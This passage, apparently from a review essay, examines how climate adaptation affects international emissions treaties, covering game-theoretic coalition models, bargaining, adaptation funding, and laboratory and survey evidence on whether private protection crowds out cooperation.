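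When pledges are more ambitious in this model, each member emits less, but so many countries drop out that world emissions rise and welfare falls. Countries then adapt more because the climate is worse. Breton and Sbragia conclude that a treaty with many members and modest targets is better than one with few members and ambitious targets. They find that welfare is highest when the target is modest enough for every country to join, and that this target is weaker when countries can adapt.

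In another variant, treaty members coordinate their adaptation but still set their emissions separately. Members then adapt somewhat less, outsiders respond by adapting less too, and emissions fall a little, much as in an adaptation-only treaty, but participation stays the same.

### Does acting as a bloc explain the difference?

Breton and Sbragia attribute the contrast with earlier work to the terms of the treaty. When members act as a bloc, a departure changes what the whole bloc does, and this reaction makes the large adaptation-only and full treaties stable. Under a pledge system, a country that leaves gives up its pride in meeting the target, and the others go on deciding for themselves. The large treaties do depend on joint decisions, but these may not fully explain the difference, because members of the pledge model who coordinate their adaptation also act as a bloc on adaptation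 and still attract no new members.

The weight given to damage probably matters too. In the pledge model, damage depends on average emissions, so with 100 countries, each country's own emissions barely affect the damage it suffers. The main case has γ and δ of about 0.0001 in the units of the offset example. The smallest γ for which the earlier paper reports results is 0.006. At that value, only five of 100 countries join an adaptation-only treaty, and it hardly affects costs. Countries that cut almost nothing on their own have few cuts to shift onto others, so an agreement to build less adaptation can't prevent much shifting. A fair test of the bloc explanation would change the treaty's terms while keeping the weight of damage the same, which neither paper does.

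### How close is the Paris Agreement to these treaties?

The pledge model comes closest to the Paris Agreement on emissions, although it gives every member the same target and real pledges differ between countries. None of the modeled treaties resembles the Agreement much on adaptation. The UN climate convention of 1992 already committed countries to cooperate in preparing for adaptation. Article 7 of the Paris Agreement goes further: it sets a global goal of improving countries' capacity to adapt, and calls for governments to plan for adaptation and share what they learn. *The Impact of Adaptation on the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* cites this growing attention to adaptation as its reason for studying full treaties, and calls the adaptation-only treaty hypothetical.

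The case for coordination in these models is that countries invest too much in adaptation, and total adaptation falls under both an adaptation-only treaty and a full treaty. The Paris Agreement, by contrast, encourages countries to adapt more. It has no provision for governments to limit their flood defences to strengthen their incentive to cut emissions, and voters in a flood-prone country would be unlikely to accept one.

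Sharing knowledge is another reason to cooperate, and a few models address it. In Passacantando and Raciti's *Adapting to Climate Change* (2026), countries can form coalitions that invest jointly in research to reduce climate damage. When adaptation also benefits other countries, as a heat-tolerant crop can, countries acting alone will develop too little of it. A treaty should therefore increase adaptation, which is much closer to the aim of Article 7.

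## Unequal countries, bargaining power and payments for adaptation

Most of the treaty models so far assume identical countries. In practice, a rich country can usually protect itself from climate damage more easily than a poor one. A well-protected country loses less if climate talks fail, so it can ask for more in return for signing. A country that cannot afford protection may want others to pay for it, which raises the question of whether rich countries could get emissions cuts in exchange.

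### What a country gets if talks fail

A party's threat point is the payoff it receives if negotiations break down. No party will accept less, and in the simplest theory of bargaining the parties share equally whatever they gain beyond their threat points. Heuson, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Which mode of funding developing countries' climate policies under the post-Kyoto framework?*, credit Auerswald and colleagues with applying the idea to adaptation. A country that adapts suffers less damage without an agreement, so it can push for a more favourable division of the burden.

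The two-country offset example can illustrate this with hypothetical numbers. Adaptation is flexible, and γ and δ both start at 1/2. Then country 1's cost of adaptation halves.

| Illustration: welfare | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal adaptation costs, no agreement | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Equal adaptation costs, joint emissions | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Country 1 adapts at half the cost, no agreement | 0.612 | 0.377 |
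| Country 1 adapts at half the cost, joint emissions, no payment | 0.595 | 0.496 |
| Country 1 adapts at half the cost, joint emissions, gain shared equally | 0.663 | 0.428 |

With unequal costs, the two countries' combined welfare is highest if each emits 0.545. Country 1 would then be worse off than with no agreement, which gives it a welfare of 0.612, so it will refuse unless country 2 pays it. A payment of 0.068 would split the gain equally. The worse-protected country therefore pays the better-protected one to cut its emissions, and is worse off than it would be with a partner as exposed as itself.

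If the countries cannot pay each other, country 1 can ask for an easier target instead. Under the standard bargaining solution, country 1 then emits 0.61 and country 2 emits 0.48. Their welfare is 0.65 and 0.43 respectively, close to the levels with the payment.

Bargaining also gives countries a reason to overbuild their defences before the talks begin. Two identical countries that build first each adapt by 0.5 if their treaty simply maximises joint welfare. If the treaty must also share the gain according to threat points, the payoffs each country would get without a deal, each adapts by 0.70, because building more raises a country's own threat point and lowers the other's. Since both do this, neither gains an advantage, and welfare under the treaty falls from 0.5 to 0.473.

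It is hard to say how strong this effect is in real talks. An equal split is a convention of the theory, and a large emitter has bargaining power for a different reason, because other countries badly want it to cut emissions. Cheap adaptation adds to a country's power only if the others believe it could cope if the talks failed.

### Unequal adaptation costs and treaty membership

Bargaining theory assumes that both countries negotiate. *Adaptation to climate change: how does heterogeneity in adaptation costs affect climate coalitions?* (Lazkano, Marrouch and Nkuiya, 2016) examines whether unequal countries would join a treaty at all. In its model, all countries have the same benefits from emissions and face the same damage, but adaptation is cheap for one group and expensive for the other. Adaptation lowers the harm from each tonne of emissions, as in the scaling example, and all countries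 choose their emissions and adaptation at the same time.

Lazkano and colleagues argue that adaptation affects free-riding through two channels. One is leakage. The other is the way a country's own emissions move as it adapts more. For damage that rises with the square of emissions, they find two cost thresholds at which the channels change direction:

| Cost of adaptation | As a country adapts more, its emissions | When others cut | Effect on joining, according to Lazkano and colleagues |
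|---|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Rise | Leakage | Both channels discourage it |
| Between the thresholds | Rise | Matching | The channels conflict, and joining may become more attractive |
| Above the upper threshold | Fall | Leakage | The channels conflict |

The effect of helping high-cost countries to adapt then depends on initial adaptation costs. If adaptation is very expensive for them and very cheap for the others, reducing their costs enough can end leakage and may strengthen participation. If they start between the thresholds, cheaper adaptation can push them into the first row, where no country has a reason to join.

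But the first row cannot occur, because at costs that low the vulnerability parameter υ falls below B″, and the emissions level the model picks out is worse for the country than slightly higher or lower levels. Lazkano and colleagues reverse the sign of this condition. The same mistake leads them to report that leakage always occurs when damage rises linearly with emissions. Their formula instead gives matching, as in the scaling example, and their own explanation describes a country that emits more when others emit more. So the pessimistic case, in which narrowing the gap destroys the prospects for a treaty, has no support.

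The two channels are also linked. Both describe how a country reacts to a rise in world emissions, so both change direction at the upper threshold, which is the cost at which adaptation removes a third of the harm from each tonne. A country that can remove less than a third responds to others' cuts with leakage, and one that can remove more responds with matching. Cheaper adaptation for poor countries could therefore turn leakage into matching, although among identical countries matching seldom produces a large treaty that achieves much.

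For this kind of damage, Lazkano and colleagues argue from the direction of the two channels rather than deriving the size of stable treaties. They mention that numerical examples can produce large coalitions, but that these are sensitive to the parameters. For linear damage, they prove that a stable treaty has at most three members, whatever the costs. The ten-country example with near-perfect adaptation is an exception to that limit, but only in a very narrow range.

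A more solid result is that world emissions rise when adaptation becomes cheaper for either group, if damage is linear. Lazkano and colleagues attribute this to a narrower cost gap, but it also happens when adaptation becomes even cheaper for the low-cost countries, which widens the gap. They conclude that the fund created at the 2010 Cancún climate conference to help developing countries adapt may raise emissions without bringing more countries into a treaty. This risk is a reason to pair such funds with help for emissions cuts rather than to leave poor countries unprotected.

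### Models calibrated to world regions

The models above have only two types of country. *The Role of Proactive Adaptation in International Climate Change Mitigation Agreements* (de Bruin, Weikard and Dellink, 2011) uses twelve unequal world regions. Its model, AD-STACO, adds proactive adaptation to STACO, an existing applied model of climate coalitions. De Bruin and colleagues check the stability of all 4,083 possible coalitions of two or more regions, as well as the case of no coalition.

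They find that when regions adapt less, a coalition of all twelve has higher payoffs, but its members also have more to gain by leaving. The same happens in the offset example. Suppose three identical countries build their defences and then sign a treaty that covers only emissions. If each has built 0.97, the amount it would choose without a treaty, it gets 0.15 as a member and would gain 0.12 by leaving. If each has built only 0.46, the best amount for all three jointly, it gets 0.31 but would gain 0.19 by leaving. The treaty requires deeper cuts when defences are lower, so a country saves more by leaving.

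This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve a treaty by restraining adaptation, because restraint makes full cooperation more valuable but also less stable. De Bruin and colleagues also find that members of the best-performing stable coalition can raise their payoffs by adapting more than they otherwise would. The likely reason is the commitment effect of prior adaptation.

More recent work uses RICE, a model of the world economy and climate that the economist William Nordhaus developed. *Adaptation and Mitigation in the Context of International Environmental Agreements*, a doctoral thesis (Furini, 2020), updates a 1996 version to start in 2015, with World Bank figures for population and output and more recent estimates of damage. The updated model has six regions: the United States, Japan, the European Union, China, the former Soviet Union and the rest of the world. In each period,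 each region chooses what share of its climate damage to avoid, from none to all.

Without adaptation, every region responds to others' cuts by emitting more, and no coalition is stable. With adaptation, four of the six regions match others' cuts, even though adaptation and mitigation remain substitutes. Four two-region coalitions also become stable in the sense that neither member gains by leaving.

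Furini's result is the closest this literature comes to evidence that matching could occur with realistic numbers. But it comes from a damage function that economists assumed and then fitted to estimates, and no one has observed regions behaving this way. Furini also says that this part of the thesis needs more work before its results are robust. Even with only six players, one of which combines India, Africa and Latin America into a single government, adaptation brings together only two regions.

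Payments between members make far more difference. When Furini lets a coalition redistribute its gains in the best possible way, all six regions cooperate, with or without adaptation. Such payments can hold a coalition together whenever its total gains are large enough to give every member at least what it could get by leaving. A region that can protect itself well may be expensive to keep, for the same reason that country 1 could demand a payment in the bargaining illustration. In Furini's simulations, however, adaptation increases the surplus that the full coalition has left after giving each region what it could get by leaving.

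The calculation assumes that regions will hand over the money as agreed, although a region that has to pay would often rather not.

### Paying for protection abroad

Rich countries have promised poor ones money for adaptation for years. The 2009 Copenhagen conference set a goal of 100 billion dollars a year by 2020 for emissions cuts and adaptation together. The Green Climate Fund was meant to be the centre of this effort, but its contributions added up to only 11.4 billion dollars when Winkler (2023), in *On the Relationship between Adaptation and Mitigation*, looked them up. (The fund is one channel among several, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

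Winkler asks when a self-interested rich country (North) would pay for adaptation in a poor one (South) that cannot borrow enough to protect itself. North first decides how much to invest, and then both countries set their emissions. South cannot repay North in money. It could promise to emit less, but no international body would enforce the promise once North had invested. North can therefore benefit only if the investment changes how much South wants to emit.

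Ordinary adaptation changes this in the wrong direction, as the offset example with prior adaptation showed. If country 1 had paid for country 2's protection in that example, the climate would have been worse and country 1 would have made a larger share of the emissions cuts.

Winkler shows that North invests in South's adaptation only if each extra euro lowers South's emissions by enough to save North a euro of damage. Adaptation reduces the harm South suffers from its last tonne of emissions, so South emits less only if the project also reduces the cost of cutting that tonne, and by a larger amount. A dam protects against floods and droughts, and can meet this condition if it also replaces coal power with hydropower. Heat-tolerant crops probably leave South's cost of cutting emissions unchanged, and air conditioning raises its demand for energy, so North has no reason to fund either.

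The result holds under several changes to the model. North might also benefit from the project because its own firms win the construction contracts or because fewer people migrate from South to North. Unless these benefits alone cover the whole cost of the project, North still needs South's emissions to fall. The result also holds if damage reduces economic output or if emissions accumulate over time.

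If North cares only about South's emissions, it could fund clean energy directly. In Winkler's model, the protection a project offers helps North only by making South willing to accept the project. Winkler suggests that funds could bundle adaptation projects with emissions cuts, which seems more practical than relying on single projects to do both, because few do both well. Bundling does not remove the problem of trust, because South may accept a sea wall and neglect the emissions cuts unless those cuts are built into what North pays for, as they are with a wind farm.

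Winkler discusses two earlier studies that reach the same condition but differ on how often projects meet it. Buob and Stephan (2013) doubted that projects often would. Sakamoto and colleagues (2020) were more hopeful because, in their model, clean energy needs workers and a worse climate makes workers less productive, so protecting people from heat makes clean energy cheaper. This effect is possible, but it would have to outweigh the ordinary effect of protection on South's incentives.

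Heuson and colleagues argue that, barring altruism, a donor will keep paying only if the recipient cuts emissions more as a result. They apply this test to four uses of climate funds, some of which fail it: making poor countries less vulnerable, compensating them for losses, cutting emissions and adapting. Money for emissions cuts seems most likely to pass, because it makes each cut cheaper for the recipient. The other three reduce the recipient's net losses from a disaster, which normally weakens its reason to cut emissions.

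In this model, countries set their emissions before they adapt, the reverse of Winkler's order, and this reverses the problem of trust too. South may worry that a selfish North will have no further reason to pay for the sea wall once South has cut its emissions, so South needs either the money in advance or a donor it trusts to pay later.

Funding could also change the negotiations. If North makes South safer, South's threat point improves and it can ask for more in any later agreement. Rich countries may therefore have a strategic reason to delay adaptation funding, although there are simpler explanations for a reluctance to spend. However, Heuson and colleagues cite work by Pittel and Rübbelke in which adaptation funding makes developing countries more willing to join an agreement by making the negotiations seem fairer to them. Neither Winkler's test nor that of Heuson and colleagues includes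 this benefit, which could matter more to a donor than a single project's effect on emissions.

Some donors pay because they think they ought to. Winkler cites a 2016 study by Eyckmans and colleagues that assumes this motive and finds a high risk that the transfers would replace what the recipient would have spent anyway, except in very poor countries that could not borrow.

### Insurance as a reward for cutting emissions

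Another proposal is to make the cost of protection depend on emissions cuts. In *Using adaptation insurance to incentivize climate-change mitigation* (Doncaster, Tavoni and Dyke, 2017), everyone must buy insurance that covers adaptation to climate disasters, and can also contribute to a voluntary fund for emissions cuts. Everyone's premium falls as the fund approaches its target, and the insurance is free if the fund reaches it.

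Doncaster and colleagues illustrate this with a 2013 British levy intended to raise 1.3 billion pounds a year for green energy, or about 49 pounds from each of 26.4 million households. They calculate that self-interested households would reach the target voluntarily if the undiscounted premium were at least four times that share, or 197 pounds. At exactly that premium, half the households would pay 98 pounds each and the other half would free-ride.

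This conclusion depends on how the model sets the payoffs. In the model, a household that does not contribute pays a premium that rises with the number of other free-riders, even when the fund is full and the discount should have reduced the premium to zero. If the discount is the same for everyone, as the proposal says, a household that pays 98 pounds into a fund of 1.3 billion pounds lowers its own premium by less than a hundredth of a penny, so it does better to keep the money and free-ride.

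With a common discount, a player recoups its contribution only if its own premium is at least as large as the whole target. No household could meet that condition, but one of a few large countries conceivably could. With ten equal countries, each one's premium would have to be ten times its share of the target, whereas Doncaster and colleagues require four times.

The scheme also needs someone to enforce it. Doncaster and colleagues assume that the state makes insurance compulsory, as New Zealand does for earthquakes, but no authority could impose a premium on the United States or China. Someone would also have to fund the discount. The researchers assume that reaching the target removes the need for adaptation, but insurers would still face claims for floods caused by past emissions. The British government dropped its 2013 target within a year because of opposition to adding about 50 pounds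 to household energy bills, so a compulsory premium of four times that amount would probably not have lasted long either.

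## Laboratory experiments that offer private protection

In the models, governments work out how a sea wall will affect their own emissions and those of other countries. Experimenters can test a simpler version of this choice by giving a group of people money, presenting them with a shared danger, and letting each player pay for a defence that protects everyone or one that protects only the buyer. In ordinary public-goods experiments, which offer no private defence, players usually contribute much of their money to the group, although a purely self-interested player would contribute nothing. If players contribute less once they can buy their own safety, private protection has crowded out cooperation.

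### The private solution trap

*The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 7,504 university students in 34 countries. Each group of four had two "rich" players, who started with 120 units of money, and two "poor" players, who started with 80. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay up to 20 units towards a private solution, a public solution or both. A private solution cost 60 units and protected only its owner, while the public solution cost 160 and protected the whole group. After the tenth round, protected players kept their remaining money and unprotected players lost theirs.

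The public solution is cheaper, at 40 units per player if shared equally, compared with 60 for private protection. A group that buys only the public solution keeps 240 units, while a group of four private buyers keeps 160. Unlike the basic emissions game, this is not a prisoners' dilemma, because a player whose 40 units would complete the public solution saves 20 units by paying them instead of buying private protection. Any division of the 160-unit public cost in which nobody pays more than 60 is a Nash equilibrium, as is the outcome in which all four buy private protection. Contributing is difficult because it requires trusting the other three to pay. Private protection removes the risk that they won't, and its price limits how much of the public cost they can shift onto any one player.

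Groups kept an average of 86 units, and only 15 of the 1,876 groups kept the full 240. The public solution succeeded in 61 percent of groups, but in four out of five of those at least one player had also bought private protection, so the group paid twice for the same safety. Completed private solutions cost the average group about 113 units, which is most of the difference between the 86 units kept and the full 240.

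| | Rich players | Poor players |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | 120 | 80 |
| Bought private protection | 62% | 32% |
| Fair contribution to the public solution, as players judged it before the game | 51 | 32 |
| Actual contribution to the public solution | 38 | 32 |
| Had no protection at the end and lost everything | 6% | 16% |

If everyone had paid what the players called fair, the average group would have raised 167 units, just enough for the public solution. Poor players paid almost exactly their fair share, and rich players fell 14 units short of theirs. Rich players also had less to fear from failure, since the figures imply that about 17 percent of them lost everything in groups without a public solution, compared with about 41 percent of poor players.

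Malthouse and colleagues call this pattern the private solution trap. People who can afford their own protection buy it, the cheaper public solution may go unbuilt, and inequality grows. They report that the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, rose from 0.10 to 0.71 within groups. An increase is plausible, but this one looks too large. Among four players the coefficient cannot exceed 0.75, its value when one player has all the money, so an average of 0.71 would mean that one player had nearly all the money in almost every group. Yet only 11 percent of players ended with no protection.

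Nearly the same share of players bought private protection whether they had earned their starting money in an arithmetic task or won it in a lottery, although the source of the money affected what they called fair. Culture seems to matter more. Students bought more private protection in countries whose cultures accept hierarchy or favour mastery, meaning changing the social and natural world to reach one's goals. They bought less in countries that value harmony, meaning fitting into that world. However, this comparison covers only 30 countries and was not part of the study's original plan. No other national characteristic that Malthouse and colleagues examined explained how often players bought private protection.

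Contributing early and cooperating conditionally were both associated with success nearly everywhere. Each extra unit that a group put into the public solution in the first round was associated with 11 percent higher odds of completing it. For a group with the average 61 percent chance, ten more units would mean a chance of about 82 percent. One additional conditional cooperator, a player who gives more after the others have given more, would raise the chance from 61 percent to about 71 percent.

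Persuading people to pay early might work less well than this suggests. Part of the link is arithmetic, because each unit paid in the first round leaves one less to raise later. Groups that start generously probably also contain more generous people.

A larger limitation is that every version of the experiment offered private protection, so the results cannot show how many groups would have succeeded without it. The 39 percent of groups that failed may have done so because players bought private protection, or players may have bought it because they could see their group failing. Smaller and earlier experiments help to distinguish between these explanations.

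### Taking the private option away

Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, devised the original game and tested it with 160 people at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Each player received 100 units over ten rounds, and the public solution cost 160 units, as in the later study. Only the price of private protection varied. When it cost 80 units, twice an equal share of the public solution, 80 percent of players solved the problem together, but when it cost 40 units, the same as an equal share, 99 percent solved it alone.

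On average, groups chose the public solution only if private protection cost at least 1.7 times an equal share of the public solution's cost. They wasted the most at intermediate prices, where some players paid for one solution and some for the other. Even at the highest price, 15 percent of players chose private protection.

Buying private protection differs from free-riding in this game, because a player who is already protected gains nothing when the others complete the public solution. Gross and De Dreu also used a separate task to measure how generous players were to strangers. Generous players gave somewhat more to the public solution, but generosity was unrelated to spending on private protection. Some players who bought it may simply have been cautious.

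In a second version, players could pay to fine one another. Fines often sustain cooperation in ordinary public-goods games, and they made the public solution more common here too, but groups ended up poorer overall. The most generous contributors fined the players who bought private protection, who fined them back, while free-riders mostly avoided fines.

This experiment shows what happens when private protection becomes cheaper, but players can always buy it. *Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that includes rounds without that option. Fifty groups of four each played ten rounds with no private solution for sale and forty rounds with one, at four prices and in varying order. The public solution cost 180 units, or 45 per player, and players started every round afresh.

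When players could not buy a private solution, 78 percent of groups built the public one. That share fell as private protection became cheaper. At a price of 45 units, no group whose members all had 90 units built the public solution, compared with 26 percent of groups in which two players had 120 units and two had 60. Because the same groups played with and without the private option, the results are direct evidence that private protection crowds out public protection.

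When private solutions cost 45 units each, four of them cost as much as one public solution, so equal groups wasted nothing by going private and avoided the risk of failing together. In unequal groups, only 55 percent of players completed a private solution at that price, and at least 19 percent had neither kind of protection, compared with 7 percent in equal groups.

Unequal groups still built the public solution more often, presumably because their poorer members had no good alternative. At prices of 65 and 75 units, those members could not afford private protection. Inequality may also explain why 61 percent of groups succeeded in the 34-country experiment even though private protection cost only 1.5 times an equal share.

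Rich players seem to have exploited this dependence. When poor players gave less, rich players switched to private protection, and when the poor could not do the same, the poor gave more. A well-protected country has the same kind of advantage in the bargaining models.

How much rich players gave to the group depended on their generosity in the separate task. In Gross and De Dreu's equal groups, generosity had not predicted private spending, possibly because a player who chose private protection left behind only people who could also protect themselves.

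### Voting to give up private protection

In *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality*, Gross and Böhm (2020) again found that private protection crowded out cooperation. They then let groups vote on abolishing it, and the groups voted overwhelmingly in favour. Cooperation rose and inequality fell, especially between players who differed in their ability to protect themselves. Support for abolition was weaker when private protection was cheaper.

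The vote resembles an adaptation-only treaty, whose members promise to build fewer defences than they would like. The result suggests that people can understand the value of such a promise. But a computer program can enforce a ban on private protection, whereas no international body can stop a country from raising its dikes. The public solution in the game also removes the whole danger, while emissions cuts cannot undo past warming. A coastal country that gave up its defences would therefore flood even if every other country kept its promise.

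Players were less willing to let an outsider set everyone's contributions than to abolish private protection, a change that still lets each player decide how much to give. Gross and colleagues asked their groups to vote on giving an outsider this control for one round. Among the unequal groups, 51 percent of poor players but only 37 percent of rich ones voted in favour, and a majority supported the idea in just 30 percent of votes. The rich players had reason to refuse, since the outsiders favoured the public solution and made the rich pay more of its cost.

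### When protection is only partial

In all the games described so far, a player is either completely safe or loses everything. *The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation and Adaptation* (McEvoy, Haller and Blanco, 2022) uses a design closer to the climate models, in which every contribution has an effect and private protection only reduces the damage. The 192 participants at the University of Innsbruck played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds.

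Each player had 10 tokens per round and faced a possible loss of 20 tokens. Each token spent on mitigation lowered the chance of the loss by 2.5 percentage points for the whole group. Each token spent on adaptation reduced the size of that player's own loss by 1.5 tokens. Half of the groups could only mitigate, and the others could do both. In half of the groups of each type, players also made a nonbinding announcement beforehand of how much they intended to spend on mitigation.

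Purely selfish players would never mitigate in this game. Each would end a round at −10 tokens without adaptation and at −5 with it. (A reserve of 25 tokens kept players out of debt.) If everyone spent everything on mitigation, each would end at zero, so adaptation halves the gain from cooperation from 10 tokens to 5. Because selfish players already mitigate nothing, adaptation can only reduce mitigation by people who would otherwise have cooperated.

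| Tokens spent on mitigation, per player | First round | Average over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mitigation only | 6.69 | 5.74 |
| Mitigation and adaptation | 5.44 | 4.49 |
| Mitigation only, with pledges | 7.42 | 6.36 |
| Mitigation and adaptation, with pledges | 7.31 | 5.40 |

Without pledges, the option to adapt reduced first-round mitigation by 1.25 tokens, or about a fifth. McEvoy and colleagues report that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The probability is about 6 percent based on the standard errors in their paper and about 4 percent based on their regression, so the evidence is weaker than they suggest.

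Over all ten rounds, the average difference is still 1.25 tokens. It is not significant in their regression, but the effect may have persisted. The estimate is less certain because players in the same group influence one another and each version had only twelve groups. If the averages reflect the true effect, the option to adapt raised the chance of the disaster from 43 to 55 percent.

This crowding-out is much milder than in the Leiden experiments with cheap private protection, probably in part because adaptation in the Innsbruck game protects players only partially. Players who adapt still lose money if the disaster happens, so they still have a reason to want others to mitigate, and some reason to do so themselves.

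Pledges raised first-round mitigation by 1.87 tokens when players could adapt and by 0.73 when they could not. Only the first increase is statistically significant, and McEvoy and colleagues conclude that pledges work better when adaptation is available. But that conclusion depends on a difference between the two increases, and the observed difference of 1.14 tokens, with a standard error of about 0.86, could easily be due to chance.

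At first, players largely believed one another, and between 75 and 81 percent spent at least what they had pledged in the first round. Later they pledged less and broke their pledges more often, and over the ten rounds the average effect of pledging was no longer significant. Still, players who heard larger pledges mitigated more. This is somewhat encouraging for the Paris Agreement, which also relies on pledges, though McEvoy and colleagues mention a 2016 experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which having players grade one another's pledges did little good.

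The experiment also provides a rough counterpart to the reaction function. In the first round, a player who expected one more token of mitigation from the other three spent about 0.3 tokens more. The option to adapt did not measurably change this. In the treaty models, matching depends on how countries adjust their defences, but these players matched even without the option to adapt, apparently out of reciprocity. We should be cautious about the 0.3, since generous people may simply expect others to be generous too.

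### Does greater danger make people cooperate?

Two further experiments varied how much players stood to lose. Neither included a version without private protection, so they cannot test whether it crowds out emissions cuts, but they show when people prefer one to the other.

In *To mitigate or to adapt? Collective action under asymmetries in vulnerability to losses* (2014), Blanco, Dutcher and Haller let 148 students put their money into mitigation, adaptation or a productive fund that paid back one unit per token. The version published in 2020 calls mitigation public insurance and adaptation private insurance. The group would have done best if each player had put eight tokens into mitigation. Players put in about 3.3 tokens in groups where everyone faced a loss of 25 units, and about 1.7 in groups where everyone faced a loss of 15.

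In mixed groups, players with more to lose mitigated more than their partners. They seem to have mitigated less than they would have in groups where everyone had as much to lose, although that difference is only marginally significant. The players with less to lose free-rode on them and put more into the productive fund. Groups made up only of low-loss players mitigated least, and their members bought the most private protection. This fits the theory that mitigation and adaptation are substitutes.

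They also seem to have bought more protection than was profitable. Each token of adaptation reduced a player's loss by 1.1 units, so its expected return was higher than the productive fund's only if the loss was almost certain. That was the case only when the group spent three tokens or fewer on mitigation, and the low-loss groups spent about seven on average. Presumably their members disliked the risk enough to pay extra for safety, as many players did in Leiden.

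Hasson, Löfgren and Visser (2009; journal version 2010), in *Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, found no such effect of vulnerability. They asked students at the University of Cape Town to imagine themselves as policymakers and choose once whether to spend a fixed budget on mitigation or adaptation. Only 26.5 percent chose mitigation. The share was 28 percent when a disaster would do moderate damage and 25 percent when it would do severe damage.

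The results cover 64 students, so these percentages amount to nine and eight out of 32. A sample this small could miss a considerable effect. The rules of the game also gave little reason to expect one. Adaptation removed a fixed share of the damage, so raising vulnerability by half increased both the gain from cooperating and the temptation not to cooperate by half. In Innsbruck, a token of adaptation saved 1.1 units whatever the size of the loss, while a token of mitigation saved an unprotected player an average of 0.75 units with the large loss and 0.45 with the small one. Choosing mitigation over adaptation therefore meant giving up less when the loss was large. As in the treaty models, the results depend a good deal on whether adaptation reduces damage by a share or by a fixed amount.

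Hasson and colleagues note that 26.5 percent is low compared with the 30 to 50 percent that other South African experiments had found in ordinary public-goods games. They suggest that some students chose adaptation because it is a sensible response to climate change in its own right. A player who builds a dike looks prudent rather than selfish, unlike one who gives nothing in an ordinary game. This could make private protection more tempting to real governments as well, but the evidence is weak because the comparison is between different games played by different students.

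About 61 percent of participants said afterwards that they would mitigate if the other three players all did, compared with 36 percent if none of the others did. No money depended on these answers. Students who distrusted other people were less likely to have chosen mitigation, although this result is only weakly significant.

### From students to governments

Malthouse and colleagues defend their use of students by arguing that students in different countries are similar in age and education, so differences between them are more likely to reflect culture. This similarity helps in comparing Ghana with Denmark, but not in predicting what either government will do. The players earned an average of £5.20, could not talk to one another, and knew they would finish within an hour. Governments, by contrast, negotiate with the same partners for decades and answer to voters who may prefer local protection,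 such as a sea wall, to a treaty.

Hasson and colleagues reply that individuals also make governments' decisions. They expect only the general pattern to hold for countries, and think it unclear whether countries would cooperate more or less than individuals. McEvoy and colleagues are more cautious and consider their results most informative for medium-sized groups, such as a community deciding whether to build dikes or manage a forest against wildfire.

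In one respect, the games resemble international politics more than life within a country. Warren, writing for the British Psychological Society about the experiment with unequal groups, points out that people usually pay for public services through their taxes even if they use private ones. A family with private health insurance still helps to fund public hospitals. No world government taxes countries to fund emissions cuts, so a country that has paid for its own protection, such as dikes in the Netherlands, can reduce its contribution to those cuts, much as the players did.

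Fixed thresholds are a more serious problem. In the 34-country game, a total of 159 units gives no protection and 160 gives complete protection, so the last contributor can be decisive. The Leiden games have the same kind of threshold. Such thresholds make cooperation easier than in the standard climate models, where each tonne does a little harm and no single country's cut is decisive. But they also make private protection a perfect substitute for the public solution. A player who has spent 60 units on private protection no longer benefits if the group succeeds, whereas a country behind a good sea wall is still exposed to other climate damage. Private protection may therefore crowd out cooperation more in these games than we should expect between countries.

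The threat of losing everything probably pushes people towards private protection too. A cautious player may buy it even if the group looks likely to succeed. Most countries face damage that grows gradually and takes only part of their income, which gives them less reason to insure against a complete failure of climate policy. But the threat of total loss also makes players more anxious to complete the public solution, so we cannot tell from these games which of the two it favours overall. The Innsbruck design avoids both the threshold and the total loss, so its reduction of about a fifth, though uncertain, seems a better guide than the Leiden results.

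None of these experiments tests the claim that adaptation can enlarge a climate treaty. To test it, experimenters would have to let players choose whether to join a coalition whose members set their contributions jointly, and give only some groups access to private protection. Each group would also need more than four players, because a coalition of three, the usual size in the basic treaty models, would already include almost everyone in a group of four.

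## Surveys and country data on whether adaptation displaces emissions cuts

In the laboratory games, players bought private protection with money they could otherwise have kept. Most research outside the laboratory uses a weaker test, in which researchers tell people about adaptation and then ask whether they support emissions cuts. A smaller group of studies compares countries to see whether those that can protect themselves promise or make smaller emissions cuts.

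Psychologists have two competing hypotheses about how learning about adaptation affects people's support for emissions cuts. Under risk compensation, people who learn that they can protect themselves feel safer and care less about the cause of the danger, as some motorists may drive less carefully once they wear seat belts. Under risk salience, hearing about flood barriers reminds people that floods are coming, so they want more done about emissions.

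### What people say after hearing about adaptation

In *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015) gave people a news article about an irrigation technology. One version said it improved efficiency, another that it reduced emissions, and a third that it made farms less vulnerable to drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher political priority than moderates who read the other versions, and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce these effects. Willingness to subsidise the technology is also a poor measure of support for emissions cuts, since these readers had been told that it helped farms cope with drought. The firmer finding is that learning about adaptation did not reduce support for mitigation or concern about climate change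 in either experiment.

Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, found that people who had first answered questions about adapting to sea-level rise in their own area were more willing to reduce their personal emissions than people who had not. This held whether or not they believed in climate change.

In the summer of 2014, 800 members of a British online panel read that climate change would bring more storms, heatwaves and floods. They then read a text about either cutting emissions (mitigation) or coping with the effects (adaptation). On average, which text they read made no difference to any of six attitude scales, which included support for mitigation policies and a direct question about whether people would worry less about emissions if the government adapted. But people who had been less concerned about climate change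 supported mitigation policies more after the adaptation text than after the mitigation text, while highly concerned people tended to respond more to the mitigation text. These differences were small compared with the effect of prior concern. Nobody read only the introduction, so the experiment could not test whether the adaptation text raised or lowered support compared with reading neither text.

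Urban and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments in four countries and concluded that adaptation and mitigation do not undermine each other. In two of the experiments, thinking about adaptation beforehand made attitudes to mitigation more favourable, according to a summary by Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025) in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*.

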